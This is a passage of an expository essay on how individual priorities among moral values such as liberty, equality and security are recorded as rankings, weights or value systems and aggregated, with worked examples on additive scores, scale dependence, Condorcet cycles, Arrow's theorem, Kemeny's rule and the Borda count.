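# Combining people's priorities among moral values: how rankings are recorded, compared and aggregated

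## Values, priorities and the problem of combining them

A value is a general standard, such as liberty, security or fairness, that a person uses to judge actions and policies. Most people hold several values and care about some more than others. A person's priorities are their ranking of these values by importance, which may also record how much more one matters than another. Two people can hold the same values but rank them differently. A group that wants to act on its values therefore needs a way to combine its members' rankings into one, or a reason not to combine them. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem.

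Much of the survey work is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, distinguishes values from attitudes and norms by how widely they apply. Honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends, while an attitude usually concerns one action, object or situation. Going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation, so whether someone goes depends on how much each of these values matters to them relative to the others. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, adds that people are rarely aware of their values until they have to choose between two they cherish. This makes it hard to survey people's priorities, since some respondents will be working out their answers on the spot.

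### Why a ranking of values is not a ballot

Voters in an election rank the candidates themselves, one of whom takes office. When people rank values such as liberty, someone must still judge how far each available option, such as a council's proposed budget, serves those values. Two people with the same ranking of values may judge this differently and so want different budgets.

This is one reason why the usual rules for combining votes do not carry over unchanged, according to *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025). Those rules treat each option as atomic, with no inner parts, but a value contains a person's judgements about which actions it favours and which it condemns. A longer version of the paper, *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), adds that although people rank values, the purpose is to choose actions, so a method of combining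 rankings should take account of the decisions its result would lead to. If everybody understood the values alike, an ordinary voting rule could at least produce a group ranking of them, but it is doubtful that they do.

Computer scientists in this field therefore record more than a ranking. They usually record a value system, which consists of a set of values, a set of options, and a person's or group's interpretation and priorities. The interpretation is their view of how far each option promotes or harms each value. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) defines these four parts and applies them to a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The options were six policies, including that the municipality should take the lead, that inhabitants should do it themselves, and that the market should decide.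 The five values, drawn from the reasons residents gave, were cost-effectiveness, preservation of nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. Each resident's interpretation was a grid with a yes-or-no entry for every pairing of a value with a policy, and their priorities were a ranking of the values. Only the grid and the ranking varied between residents, so the researchers had to combine those.

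Other authors cut the parts up differently, and the mathematical forms vary too, from plain rankings to tables of numbers.

### Disagreement about meaning, disagreement about importance

Funeral dress is a standard example of how people can interpret the same value differently. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* that Western cultures treat black clothes as a sign of respect for the dead, while Asian cultures may favour white. Two mourners can therefore both rank respect above everything else and still wear different colours. A third mourner might agree that black is the respectful colour but wear yellow because self-expression matters more to him. He differs from the mourner in black only in how important he considers each value. An observer who records only whether each guest wore black could not distinguish the guest in white, who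 interprets respect differently, from the guest in yellow, who ranks it lower.

The distinction matters when combining the mourners' views. The first two mourners' priorities are easy to combine, since both put respect first, but their interpretations are harder. Suppose one gives black the highest possible mark for respect and white the lowest, and the other does the reverse. Averaging their marks gives both colours the same mark, as if the colour of clothes had nothing to do with respect, which neither mourner believes.

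Abia Alonso and colleagues find the same problem in politics. Two citizens may both rank security first, though one wants widespread gun ownership for self-defence and the other wants strict gun control. A combined value system will also rank security first, but its interpretation of security may suit neither citizen. As one solution, they suggest splitting security into "personal security" and "public security". The citizens then no longer disagree about what a value means, only about how to rank the two values, and existing methods can handle differences in ranking.

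But splitting a value requires someone to spot the ambiguity beforehand, and such ambiguity is common. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes a polluting factory that one person defends because it brings jobs to the community and another attacks because it poisons the community. Both argue from the same abstract value, the good of the community. That value could be split too, but each split gives up some of the generality that made it a value in Schwartz's sense, and a long enough list of narrow values starts to look like a list of policies.

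Even within a small group, people can also agree on what a value means but not on how important it is, or disagree on its meaning whatever importance they give it. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing, who care about power, tradition and safety. Each friend rates both options on each value from 1 to 7, and gives each value a weight for how much it counts in that person's overall score. The second and third friends both rate the private car 3 for safety, but the second gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the third gives it 0.3. The first friend rates the private car 7 and car sharing 1 on every value, and the fourth does the reverse, so the first would choose the private car and the fourth would choose car sharing whatever weights they used.

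The funeral example may give the wrong picture of how often real people differ in each way. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, start from earlier surveys in which a person's country explained only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in how important people said their values were. They suspected that nations differ more in the concrete behaviour that people associate with a value. Their motivating example was Turkey, where people rate equality as highly as other Europeans do but endorse gender equality less strongly.

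Researchers asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to list situations in which a given value mattered. For protecting the environment, 62 per cent of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 per cent of the Indians. Gaps that wide were rare, and the Indian answers were often too short or unclear to interpret, so the 3 per cent figure is not very reliable. The differences among people in the same country were more striking; in India, no example came from as many as half of the respondents.

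A second study, with 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom, tested whether people could match examples to the values they came from. The Brazilians correctly matched 94 of 138 examples and the British 110 of 137. So people had different examples in mind but usually recognised each other's, which is a milder disagreement than one over whether white clothes insult the dead. Among the exceptions was "living your own life and not following the crowd", which 83 per cent of the British students matched to freedom and 84 per cent of the Brazilians to self-discipline. Translation might explain part of that difference. Together, the two studies suggest that grouping people by nationality would leave much of the disagreement about meaning in place, because so much of it is between people in the same country.

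### Three tasks

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three tasks, and most later papers follow this division. The first, identification, is finding the values relevant to the matter at hand. Security, for instance, is relevant to traffic planning, while tradition hardly is. The second, estimation, is working out each person's priorities, or value system. The third, aggregation, is combining the individual value systems into one for the group, using a procedure called an aggregation rule. The result is called the consensus value system, though it need not be one that anyone holds.

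It is hard to tell from the final result which earlier step went wrong, or whether any did. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen called Amber, consulted about COVID-19 rules, whose estimated value system looks very different from the group's. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, the researchers may have misread her behaviour, or they may have made a mistake when combining her record with everybody else's. Amber may also simply disagree with most people.

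Priorities can also change with circumstances. A person who generally puts freedom above safety may put safety first in a pandemic, so an estimate of their priorities made for one decision may not hold for the next.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the threefold division omits the task of learning, from human examples, how well a given decision accords with a value. If a population falls into clusters with very different value systems, a single consensus may represent nobody, so Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues look for several agreements, each acceptable to the people grouped around it. Tzeng and Dignum object to treating aggregation as mere optimisation. Before a computer can find the value system closest to everybody's, somebody has to make a moral choice about what "closest" should mean and how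 much each person's distance should count.

### Who wants a combined result

Public bodies are among those who can use methods for combining people's values. In 2021, more than 10,000 participatory budgets, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend a fixed public sum, were running worldwide. Their main weakness is low turnout. Paris has one of the most successful schemes, but the 137,622 people who voted in 2023 made up only about 6.5 per cent of residents. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose that the city correct for low turnout by considering the values of the whole population alongside the votes. The idea is attractive if the city can learn the values of non-voters, but they may not answer surveys either.

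Designers of AI systems that serve many people also need a way to combine priorities. A system that answers millions of users, or advises a government, will favour some values over others whether or not its designers intend it to. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the designers' task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for people who reasonably disagree, so that nobody imposes their own. He considers three approaches: building on principles that already have wide support, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society; and adding up individual views. He calls the obstacles to the third approach "formidable".

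Gabriel also encounters the funeral problem. Many published codes of AI ethics endorse fairness, and he asks whether their authors agree on more than the word. Some people think fairness concerns only how a system treats those it judges, while others also include who gains and who loses from the technology.

### Five people and three values

Suppose five people have to agree on a ranking of liberty, equality and security. They mean the same things by the three words and agree on how each available policy would affect each value, so they disagree only about how important each value is.

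| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Liberty | Equality | Security |
| Two | Equality | Security | Liberty |

All five people rank equality above security, so a rule that reversed the two for the group would need a very strong justification. Liberty is harder to place. A majority ranks it first, which is a good reason to put it first for the group. But two of the five rank it last, while nobody ranks equality lower than second, which is a good reason to put equality first instead. Reasonable aggregation rules will therefore produce different group rankings, even though each uses the five lists correctly.

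The table holds only ordinal information, which is the order of each person's values. Cardinal information, which also covers how much more one value matters than another, might help. If each person had 100 points to divide, one member of the majority might put 35 on liberty, 33 on equality and 32 on security, and another might put 80, 15 and 5. Both have the same ranking, but if equality came out on top, the first would barely notice and the second would mind a great deal. Arrow's theorem proves that no method of combining rankings alone can meet a short list of plausible conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that ordinal preferences are not enough for satisfactory social choices.

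Points also raise the problem of interpersonal comparison. An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one person's preference or priority is stronger than, weaker than or equal to another's, such as the claim that the two people at the bottom of the table care more about keeping liberty out of first place than the other three care about putting it there. The points do not establish this, because everyone received 100 of them, whether they care deeply about politics or barely follow it. Adding up the columns assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone, and nothing on the sheets can confirm that.

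## Formal theory: ways of writing down a person's priorities

Anyone who wants to record a person's priorities has to choose a form for the record, and every form drops some information. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* lists the forms that computer scientists mostly use: orderings of the values, weights, preferences over the options themselves, and taxonomies, which arrange values in a hierarchy. Leaving taxonomies aside, one resident's priorities among liberty, equality and security might look like this:

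| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Liberty, then equality, then security |
| Ranking with ties | Liberty, then equality and security together |
| Partial ranking | Liberty above security, equality above security, no view on liberty against equality |
| Graded pairwise preferences | Liberty over equality 0.6, liberty over security 0.8, equality over security 0.7 |
| Weight vector | Liberty 0.5, equality 0.3, security 0.2 |
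| Ordering of options | Budget A, then budget B, then budget C |

### Rankings

A strict ranking orders values without ties, so someone who cares equally about two values still has to put one above the other. The ranking is complete, meaning that it covers every pair of values, and transitive, meaning that if liberty comes above equality and equality above security, then liberty comes above security. Five values can be strictly ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways.

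A ranking with ties, which mathematicians call a weak order, removes that problem. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025) describes a weak order as a series of classes from best to worst, where items in the same class are equally good. There are 541 weak orders of five values: one with a single class, 30 with two classes, 150 with three, 240 with four, and 120 with five, which are the strict rankings. Lera-Leri and colleagues say this form is popular because it is the least restrictive one that still compares every pair of items.

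A tie is ambiguous, though. The resident may have judged equality and security equally important, or she may not know how to compare them. A partial ranking separates the two cases by leaving pairs she cannot compare unranked. Philosophers often test which case applies by making one option slightly better. For example, a student may be unable to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher. If she thinks the two careers exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should decide the matter. If she still cannot choose, she did not think them exactly equal.

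A blank accurately records that the resident had no opinion, but if a calculation needs a position for every value, the researcher has to supply one. Rankings of all three types are also purely ordinal.

### Grades and weights

A matrix of graded pairwise preferences has a row and a column for each value and a number from 0 to 1 in each cell, with 0.5 meaning indifference. In an example from Lera-Leri and colleagues, people prefer environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75, so the opposite cell would normally hold 0.25. Five values make ten pairs, so filling in the matrix takes more work than ranking the values. People can also contradict themselves. Someone could enter 0.7 for liberty over equality, 0.7 for equality over security and 0.7 for security over liberty, and no ranking can match all three.

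The meaning of a grade of 0.75 depends on how it was obtained. Lera-Leri and colleagues filled in their matrices for whole countries, using the share of survey respondents who called religion important in their lives. Georgia has a grade of 0.94 for religiosity over permissiveness because 94 per cent of its respondents called religion important. Each of those people might put religiosity only slightly ahead of permissiveness, or might never have compared the two.

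A weight vector is shorter, with one number for each value. The numbers are usually positive and sum to 1. This convention becomes a substantial assumption when two people's weights are compared. Weights give a ranking, but turning a ranking into weights takes guesswork. For the ranking liberty, equality, security, one researcher might assign 3, 2 and 1 points, which gives weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Another might give each value one point more than the total for all the values below it, which gives 4, 2 and 1 points and weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Weights also don't show how certain the person was, so a guess of 0.5 looks as exact as a considered judgment.

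### The additive score

The main reason for collecting weights is to put them into an additive score, which turns a person's priorities and interpretation into a verdict on each option:

Uᵢ(a) = Σᵥ wᵢᵥ · xᵢᵥ(a)

Here xᵢᵥ(a) is person i's rating of how far option a promotes value v, and wᵢᵥ is the weight person i gives that value. The total is the sum, over all values, of the rating times the weight.

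One of the four friends in the example from Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues rates a private car 6 for power, 3 for tradition and 3 for safety. He rates car sharing 2 for power because it takes away his say over where to go, 5 for tradition because he is used to carpooling, and 5 for safety because he thinks he drives badly. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the private car scores 3.6 and car sharing 4.4, so he should share. The car scores four points higher on power and two points lower on each of the other values, so he would switch to it only if power had more than a third of the total weight.

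Adding up like this assumes that the values do not interact. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for choosing between options with several objectives, calls this condition mutual preferential independence, which means that the trade-off between any two criteria must not depend on how an option performs on a third. A practical warning sign, according to the guide, is a stakeholder who will not state a preference because "it depends". Moral values seem likely to produce such answers. A resident might accept more police cameras, giving up some liberty for security, only if the police treat every neighbourhood alike. Her trade-off between liberty and security then depends on equality, and no fixed set of weights can express it. The guide recommends redefining the criteria in such cases, since that is usually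 simpler than using a more complicated formula.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preference rankings record a person's moral conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Someone may value honesty because it enables trust, or health in order to be there for their children. If a person values honesty only as a means to trust, and both are on the list, an additive score counts trust twice. None of the six forms in the table would reveal this overlap. A group that wants to talk through a disagreement also needs to know its members' reasons.

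### Why a weight needs a scale

A weight depends on both a person's priorities and the scale used to rate the options. If we multiply all the ratings for one value by k, we must divide its weight w by k to keep the scores the same, because (w/k) × kx = wx, where x is an option's original rating.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two car routes. The route through the city centre is shorter but congested; the motorway takes a little longer and uses much less fuel. For efficiency, which they measure as time cost, the city route scores −1.8 and the motorway −2.1. For sustainability, the scores are −2.0 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1 gets totals of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so she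 takes the motorway even though it is slower and she gives efficiency more weight.

If the researchers measure time in units half as long, the efficiency scores double to −3.6 and −4.2 and the totals become −9.2 and −9.6. The same weights now give the city route the higher total, although nothing about the driver or the roads has changed. To restore the original choice, the researchers would have to halve the weight on efficiency, which makes the two weights equal. If they halved the time unit again and made the same correction, sustainability would have the larger weight. So even the order of a person's weights has no meaning unless the scales are specified.

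Decision analysts set weights by looking at the options. For each criterion, the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 100, or the analysts set the two ends of the scale in advance. They then ask how much the swing from worst to best matters. In *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the British government's manual on appraising policies, participants give the most significant swing 100 points and judge the others against it, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50. The supplement forbids weights based on importance alone and gives the example of buying a family car. If all the cars under consideration are about equally safe, safety should get little weight despite its obvious importance, because it hardly helps anyone choose between them.

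The theory requires weights to depend on how widely the outcomes vary, but people do not naturally think of importance in this way. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments that compared three ways of obtaining weights. When participants stated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range of outcomes. Weights from swing questions and trade-off questions did change, though by less than the theory requires.

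A general questionnaire about values can give the wrong weights for a particular decision. Suppose a council's proposed budgets hardly differ on security. A resident's swing weight for security should then be close to zero, even if she cares about security as much as ever. Her answer to "how important is security to you?" may be accurate and still be the wrong number to use in the additive score.

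Small errors in the weights can change the decision. In the supplement's worked example, one option beats another by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50 to 60 per cent, and lowering two others by five percentage points each, puts the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5.

### One ranking, opposite choices

Even with agreed scales, a ranking of values may not settle a choice. Take a person who ranks liberty above equality and has two options:

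| | Liberty | Equality | Score with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Option B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

If liberty has strict priority, the person picks B because it is better for liberty. With weights of 0.6 for liberty and 0.4 for equality, the person picks A, because the large gain in equality outweighs the small loss of liberty. The same is true for any weight on liberty between 0.5 and about 0.89, even though anyone with such a weight ranks liberty first. Swing weights would make equality look like this person's higher priority. The options differ by 0.1 on liberty and by 0.8 on equality, so the same trade-offs give swing weights of roughly 0.16 for liberty and 0.84 for equality.

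Strict priority is called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only when the first is the same. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) defines it for options, which are compared on the most important variable and then on the next only if they are equal. A broader version in the same paper allows several variables on one level and combines them before moving to the next level, which would suit a ranking with ties.

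The best-known moral example is the philosopher John Rawls's first principle of justice. Cooter (1989), in *Rawls's Lexical Orderings Are Good Economics*, describes it as a refusal to sacrifice basic liberty for other values such as wealth, however small the sacrifice or large the benefit. This refusal is easier to accept for basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, than for liberty in general. For example, few people would give up 0.8 of equality to gain 0.1 of liberty if that gain were only slightly lighter parking rules.

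Strict priority has a practical drawback too. If the ratings are fine enough, two options will almost never tie on the first value, so the values below it will almost never affect the choice. Tiny errors in rating the first value can also decide the outcome.

Strict priority and weighting also differ mathematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* reports that the economist Gérard Debreu proved that no standard utility function, which assigns a single number to each option, can represent a lexicographic preference. Suppose liberty and equality can each take any value from 0 to 1. The options at each level of liberty need their own stretch of numbers, from the score with no equality to the score with full equality, and no two stretches may overlap. Each stretch contains at least one fraction, but there are more levels of liberty than there are fractions, so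 the stretches cannot all fit. This matters less for a short list of options. In the table above, B ranks first with a weight of 0.9 on liberty, as it does under strict priority.

Some positions lie between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two ideas from the philosopher James Griffin, trumping and discontinuity. One value trumps another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. Discontinuity is weaker, because this may hold only once there is enough of the other value. For example, a person might reject any option that scores below 0.3 on equality and choose among the rest by liberty. Option B, at 0.1, would then lose despite being better for liberty. The Government Analysis Function describes a similar method in which officials set a minimum for each criterion and remove the options below it before weighing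 up the rest. Someone who has written down only "liberty, then equality" could hold any of these views.

### When priorities depend on the situation

Priorities that change with circumstances are hard to fit into a single ranking. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore include the options in the value system, so that each record describes a person's priorities for one decision, such as energy policy. They also argue that people find it easier to choose between concrete options than between abstract values.

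But some apparent changes of priorities are only changes in what is at stake. Suppose a person gives freedom a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4. In a normal year, a restriction on gatherings would reduce freedom by 0.3 and increase safety by 0.1. Its net effect on her score is −0.18 + 0.04 = −0.14, so she opposes it. In a pandemic, the same restriction increases safety by 0.6, so the net effect is −0.18 + 0.24 = 0.06, and she supports it. Her weights have not changed, though an observer might conclude that she now ranks safety first.

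Analysts can use the additive score to distinguish the two explanations only if the scale stays the same from year to year. If they reset 0 and 100 to the worst and best options available each time, they would record a higher weight for safety in the pandemic and could not tell whether the person's priorities or their circumstances had changed.

### Comparisons that people cannot make

Sometimes a person has no answer when asked to rank two things. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2021) calls values such as liberty and equality incommensurable if no common measure covers both, and options such as a career in law and a career in philosophy incomparable if neither seems at least as good as the other. The distinction is worth keeping because, as Chang (2013) complains in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, philosophers have used "incommensurable" for a "jumble of loosely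 related ideas".

Options can sometimes be compared even when the values involved have no common measure. If one budget is better than another for both liberty and equality, the resident can prefer it without knowing how much liberty a unit of equality is worth. Strict priority needs no exchange rate either. The problem arises when each budget is better on one value and the resident has no rule for deciding between them.

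A weight vector hides this problem because it includes an exchange rate between values even if the person doesn't have one. A more careful record could hold a range of weights and count one option as better only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. Someone unsure where liberty's weight should fall between 0.4 and 0.7 would still prefer option A to option B, since B scores higher only when the weight is above 0.89. If the range were 0.7 to 0.95, neither option would count as better.

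A council has to adopt a budget even if its members cannot compare the proposed budgets. Comparativists believe a choice can be justified only if the alternatives are comparable, which would make an incomplete record of someone's priorities a serious defect. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that a person can justify a choice between incomparable alternatives on grounds that comparativists themselves could accept. If he is right, a gap in someone's priorities is not a sign of confusion, and researchers have less reason to fill it.

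### Orderings or numbers

The approaches so far start with a number for each option under each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a value as a label, which gets its meaning in a particular setting from an ordering of the options, with ties allowed. For someone planning a journey, "sustainability" means an ordering of the available trips from least to most sustainable. The person's value system is another ordering of the same trips, derived from the orderings for each value.

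There is a good case for recording orderings rather than scores. Most travellers can say which of two trips is more sustainable but would struggle to score one 0.7 and the other 0.4. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues criticise earlier methods for requiring a number for every possible decision on every value. The Government Analysis Function finds that people's answers about order are highly repeatable, while their answers about strength are much less so. Orderings also avoid the problem with units, since doubling every score doesn't change the order.

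The overall ordering of options, the sixth form in the table, is the closest to what a decision-maker needs, but on its own it doesn't show how the person arrived at it. A preference for option A over option B is compatible with any weight on liberty below 0.89, including weights that put equality first. The ordering also doesn't show where an option proposed later would rank, whereas a person with weights only has to rate the new option.

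Numerical judgement functions keep information that orderings lose. Lera-Leri and colleagues rate each action from −1 to 1 for each value, with positive numbers for actions that promote the value and negative numbers for actions that demote it. They derived the ratings for religiosity from the answers of religious respondents in each country. In Denmark, parenthood by homosexual couples gets 0.25 and divorce 0.53; in Georgia the figures are −0.71 and −0.50. Divorce scores higher in both countries, so the orderings are identical, even though religious Danes broadly accepted both actions and religious Georgians rejected both.

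The more basic argument for numbers is that trade-offs require them. In the example with liberty and equality, B is better for liberty and A for equality. If the equality ratings change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.55 and 0.50, both orderings stay the same. But with the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, option A now scores 0.52 and option B 0.56, so the choice changes from A to B. If equality is only an ordering of the options, both sets of ratings are equally correct, and the weights cannot determine which option the person should prefer.

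Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues return to using numbers for this reason. They assume that each of a person's orderings reflects a numerical function, which may be unknown or hard to elicit, and they combine these functions with weights that sum to 1. Learning algorithms can then search for functions and weights that reproduce the comparisons people make. This is much easier for participants, who never have to state a number. But different numbers can reproduce the same comparisons, so two researchers could study the same traveller, predict all her choices correctly, and still disagree about whether she cares more about sustainability or speed.

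## Formal theory: what rankings alone allow

People answer questions about order more reliably than questions about strength, so a cautious researcher might collect only rankings and combine them into a group ranking. Mathematicians and economists have studied this problem since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections. Their theorems apply to any list of items that people can put in order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow's theorem, the most famous of them, also applies to conflicting rankings of values.

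### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose three people rank liberty, equality and security like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Liberty | Equality | Security |
| Ben | Equality | Security | Liberty |
| Carla | Security | Liberty | Equality |

An obvious method is to compare the values two at a time and follow the majority. Ana and Carla put liberty above equality, and Ana and Ben put equality above security. Liberty should then come above security, but Ben and Carla put security above liberty. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

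The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It gives a lot of power to whoever sets the agenda. If a chair first puts liberty against equality and then the winner against security, security wins. If she starts with equality against security and then puts the winner against liberty, liberty wins.

It is hard to say how often this would happen with real rankings. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the numbers of people and values grew. But people don't rank values at random, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

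The majority preferences of the five people from the beginning, three with the order liberty, equality, security and two with equality, security, liberty, do not cycle. The values can be placed on a line in the order liberty, equality, security, so that each person has a favourite point and likes values less the further they lie from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if such a line exists and the number of people is odd, majorities never cycle, and the value that wins is the favourite of the median person. Here that is liberty. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* that no line works for the rotated rankings. Whichever value is in the middle, one of Ana, Ben and Carla ranks it last.

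Tax rates lie naturally on a line, but it is much less clear how liberty, equality, security, tradition and care for nature could be arranged on one. Discussion might help. Experiments that recorded people's rankings before and after deliberation are consistent with the idea that talking brings the rankings closer to a common line. However, those experiments concerned political options, and a city could not count on the same effect for moral values.

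### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method could do better than majority voting. He wrote down conditions that a good method should meet and then worked out which methods meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their modern form. For rankings of values they amount to this:

| Condition | What it requires |
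|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings |
| Ordering | The result is a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone ranks one value strictly above another, so does the group |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two values depends only on how people rank those two |
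| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict rankings the group always adopts, whatever the others think |

Arrow proved that with at least two people and three or more values, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs meets all of them except ordering.

A coalition is decisive if the group ranks one value above another whenever all the coalition's members do. By weak Pareto, the coalition of everyone is decisive. Arrow's proof shows that any decisive coalition with more than one member contains a smaller decisive coalition.

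The argument begins with a coalition that prevails on just one pair, putting liberty above equality when everyone else ranks them the other way. Suppose its members rank liberty first, equality second and security third, while everyone else ranks equality first. The group then puts liberty above equality because the coalition prevails on that pair, and equality above security because everyone agrees. By transitivity, the group puts liberty above security. This holds however the others rank liberty against security, and by independence the group's ranking of that pair depends only on how individuals rank those two values. The coalition therefore prevails on liberty against security too. Similar steps show that it prevails on every other pair.

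We can split a decisive coalition into two parts, one ranking the values as Ana does and the other as Carla does, while everyone outside the coalition ranks them as Ben does. Both parts put liberty above equality, so the group does too. Only Carla's part puts security above equality. If the group agrees with it, Carla's part has prevailed against everyone else and is decisive by itself. If the group doesn't agree, it ranks equality at least as high as security. Since it ranks liberty above equality, it must also rank liberty above security. Only Ana's part holds that view, so Ana's part is decisive by itself. Either way a smaller coalition is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

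The theorem applies to methods that a group fixes before it knows the rankings. There are 13 ways to rank three values if ties are allowed, so a method for three people has to handle 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations. It may still work well on the combination the group actually has, as majority voting does for the five people. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and the theorem doesn't show which of them a group should give up.

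Slightly relaxing the ordering condition gains very little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard let ties be intransitive while keeping strict rankings transitive, and proved that the only methods this adds are ones that give control to a set of oligarchs, each of whom can veto a strict ranking. Most voting methods in use give up independence instead.

### Three rules for five people

Among the five people, majority voting on each pair of values puts liberty first, equality second and security third. Liberty beats each of the others by 3 to 2, and equality beats security by 5 to 0.

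In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a different rule, which chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, added up over everyone's rankings. The order liberty, equality, security matches three people's rankings exactly. Each of the other two people reverses it on liberty against equality and on liberty against security, which makes 4 disagreements in all. Putting equality first and liberty second gives 5, and the minority's ranking gives 6. The other three orders each give more than 6, so Kemeny's rule also puts liberty first.

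The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives each value points for its position in each ranking. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third, equality comes first with 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, followed by liberty with 3 × 2 = 6 and security with 2.

Now suppose the researchers remove security from the list. With two values left, first place is worth 1 point and second place nothing, so liberty wins by 3 to 2. Security came last under all three rules, but removing it changes which of the other two values comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about them. The two people in the minority had placed security between equality and liberty, which gave equality a lead of 2 points instead of 1 on each of their lists.

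Splitting a value has a similar effect. Suppose the researchers divide security into personal and public security, as Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest, and all five people put the two new values in security's old place, in whichever order they like. First place is now worth 3 points, and equality's lead over liberty grows from one point to three, at 12 to 9. If the researchers instead split liberty into personal and political liberty, and everyone ranks personal liberty above political liberty, personal liberty beats equality by 11 to 9.

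This seems to me a more serious problem for values than for elections.

The researcher decides which values go on the list and how finely to divide them, whereas candidates in an election decide for themselves whether to stand. Splitting security may be the right way to remove an ambiguity, but under Borda it still shifts the balance between liberty and equality.

Majority voting keeps liberty above equality on all of these lists. Kemeny's rule does too, but when majorities cycle, its order for two values can depend on which other values are listed. Suppose two people have Ana's ranking, three have Ben's and two have Carla's. Majorities put liberty above equality by 4 to 3, equality above security by 5 to 2 and security above liberty by 5 to 2. Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest majority and ranks equality first, then security, then liberty, with 8 disagreements. If the researchers delete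 security, liberty comes first by 4 to 3. According to Rabinowicz (2011), in *Democracy*, Kemeny knew that his rule violated independence and thought this counted against the condition.

Critics of independence have a point in some cases. In the 2000 American presidential election, independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank George W. Bush against Al Gore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as odd, because Nader was on the ballot and hardly irrelevant. Positions can also hint at strength of preference, since someone who places four values between liberty and equality probably sees a larger gap than someone who places them side by side. However, the number of values in between also depends on which values are on the list.

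Rules that violate independence also tend to let people gain by misreporting their rankings. If two of the three people who favour liberty pretend to rank security above equality, equality drops to 5 Borda points and liberty wins with 6. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that his scheme was for honest people. Residents have a reason to lie about their values if they know their answers will influence a budget, whereas respondents to an anonymous survey have little reason to do so.

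### Adler's advisors

Arrow required complete rankings from each person and from the group. But a person may be unable to compare two values, and a group's ranking may also have gaps. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) worked out what happens if both can be incomplete. He studied ethical theories in which moral facts consist of what a community of advisors would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. The advisors rank actions, policies or states of the world, but the mathematics applies equally to values.

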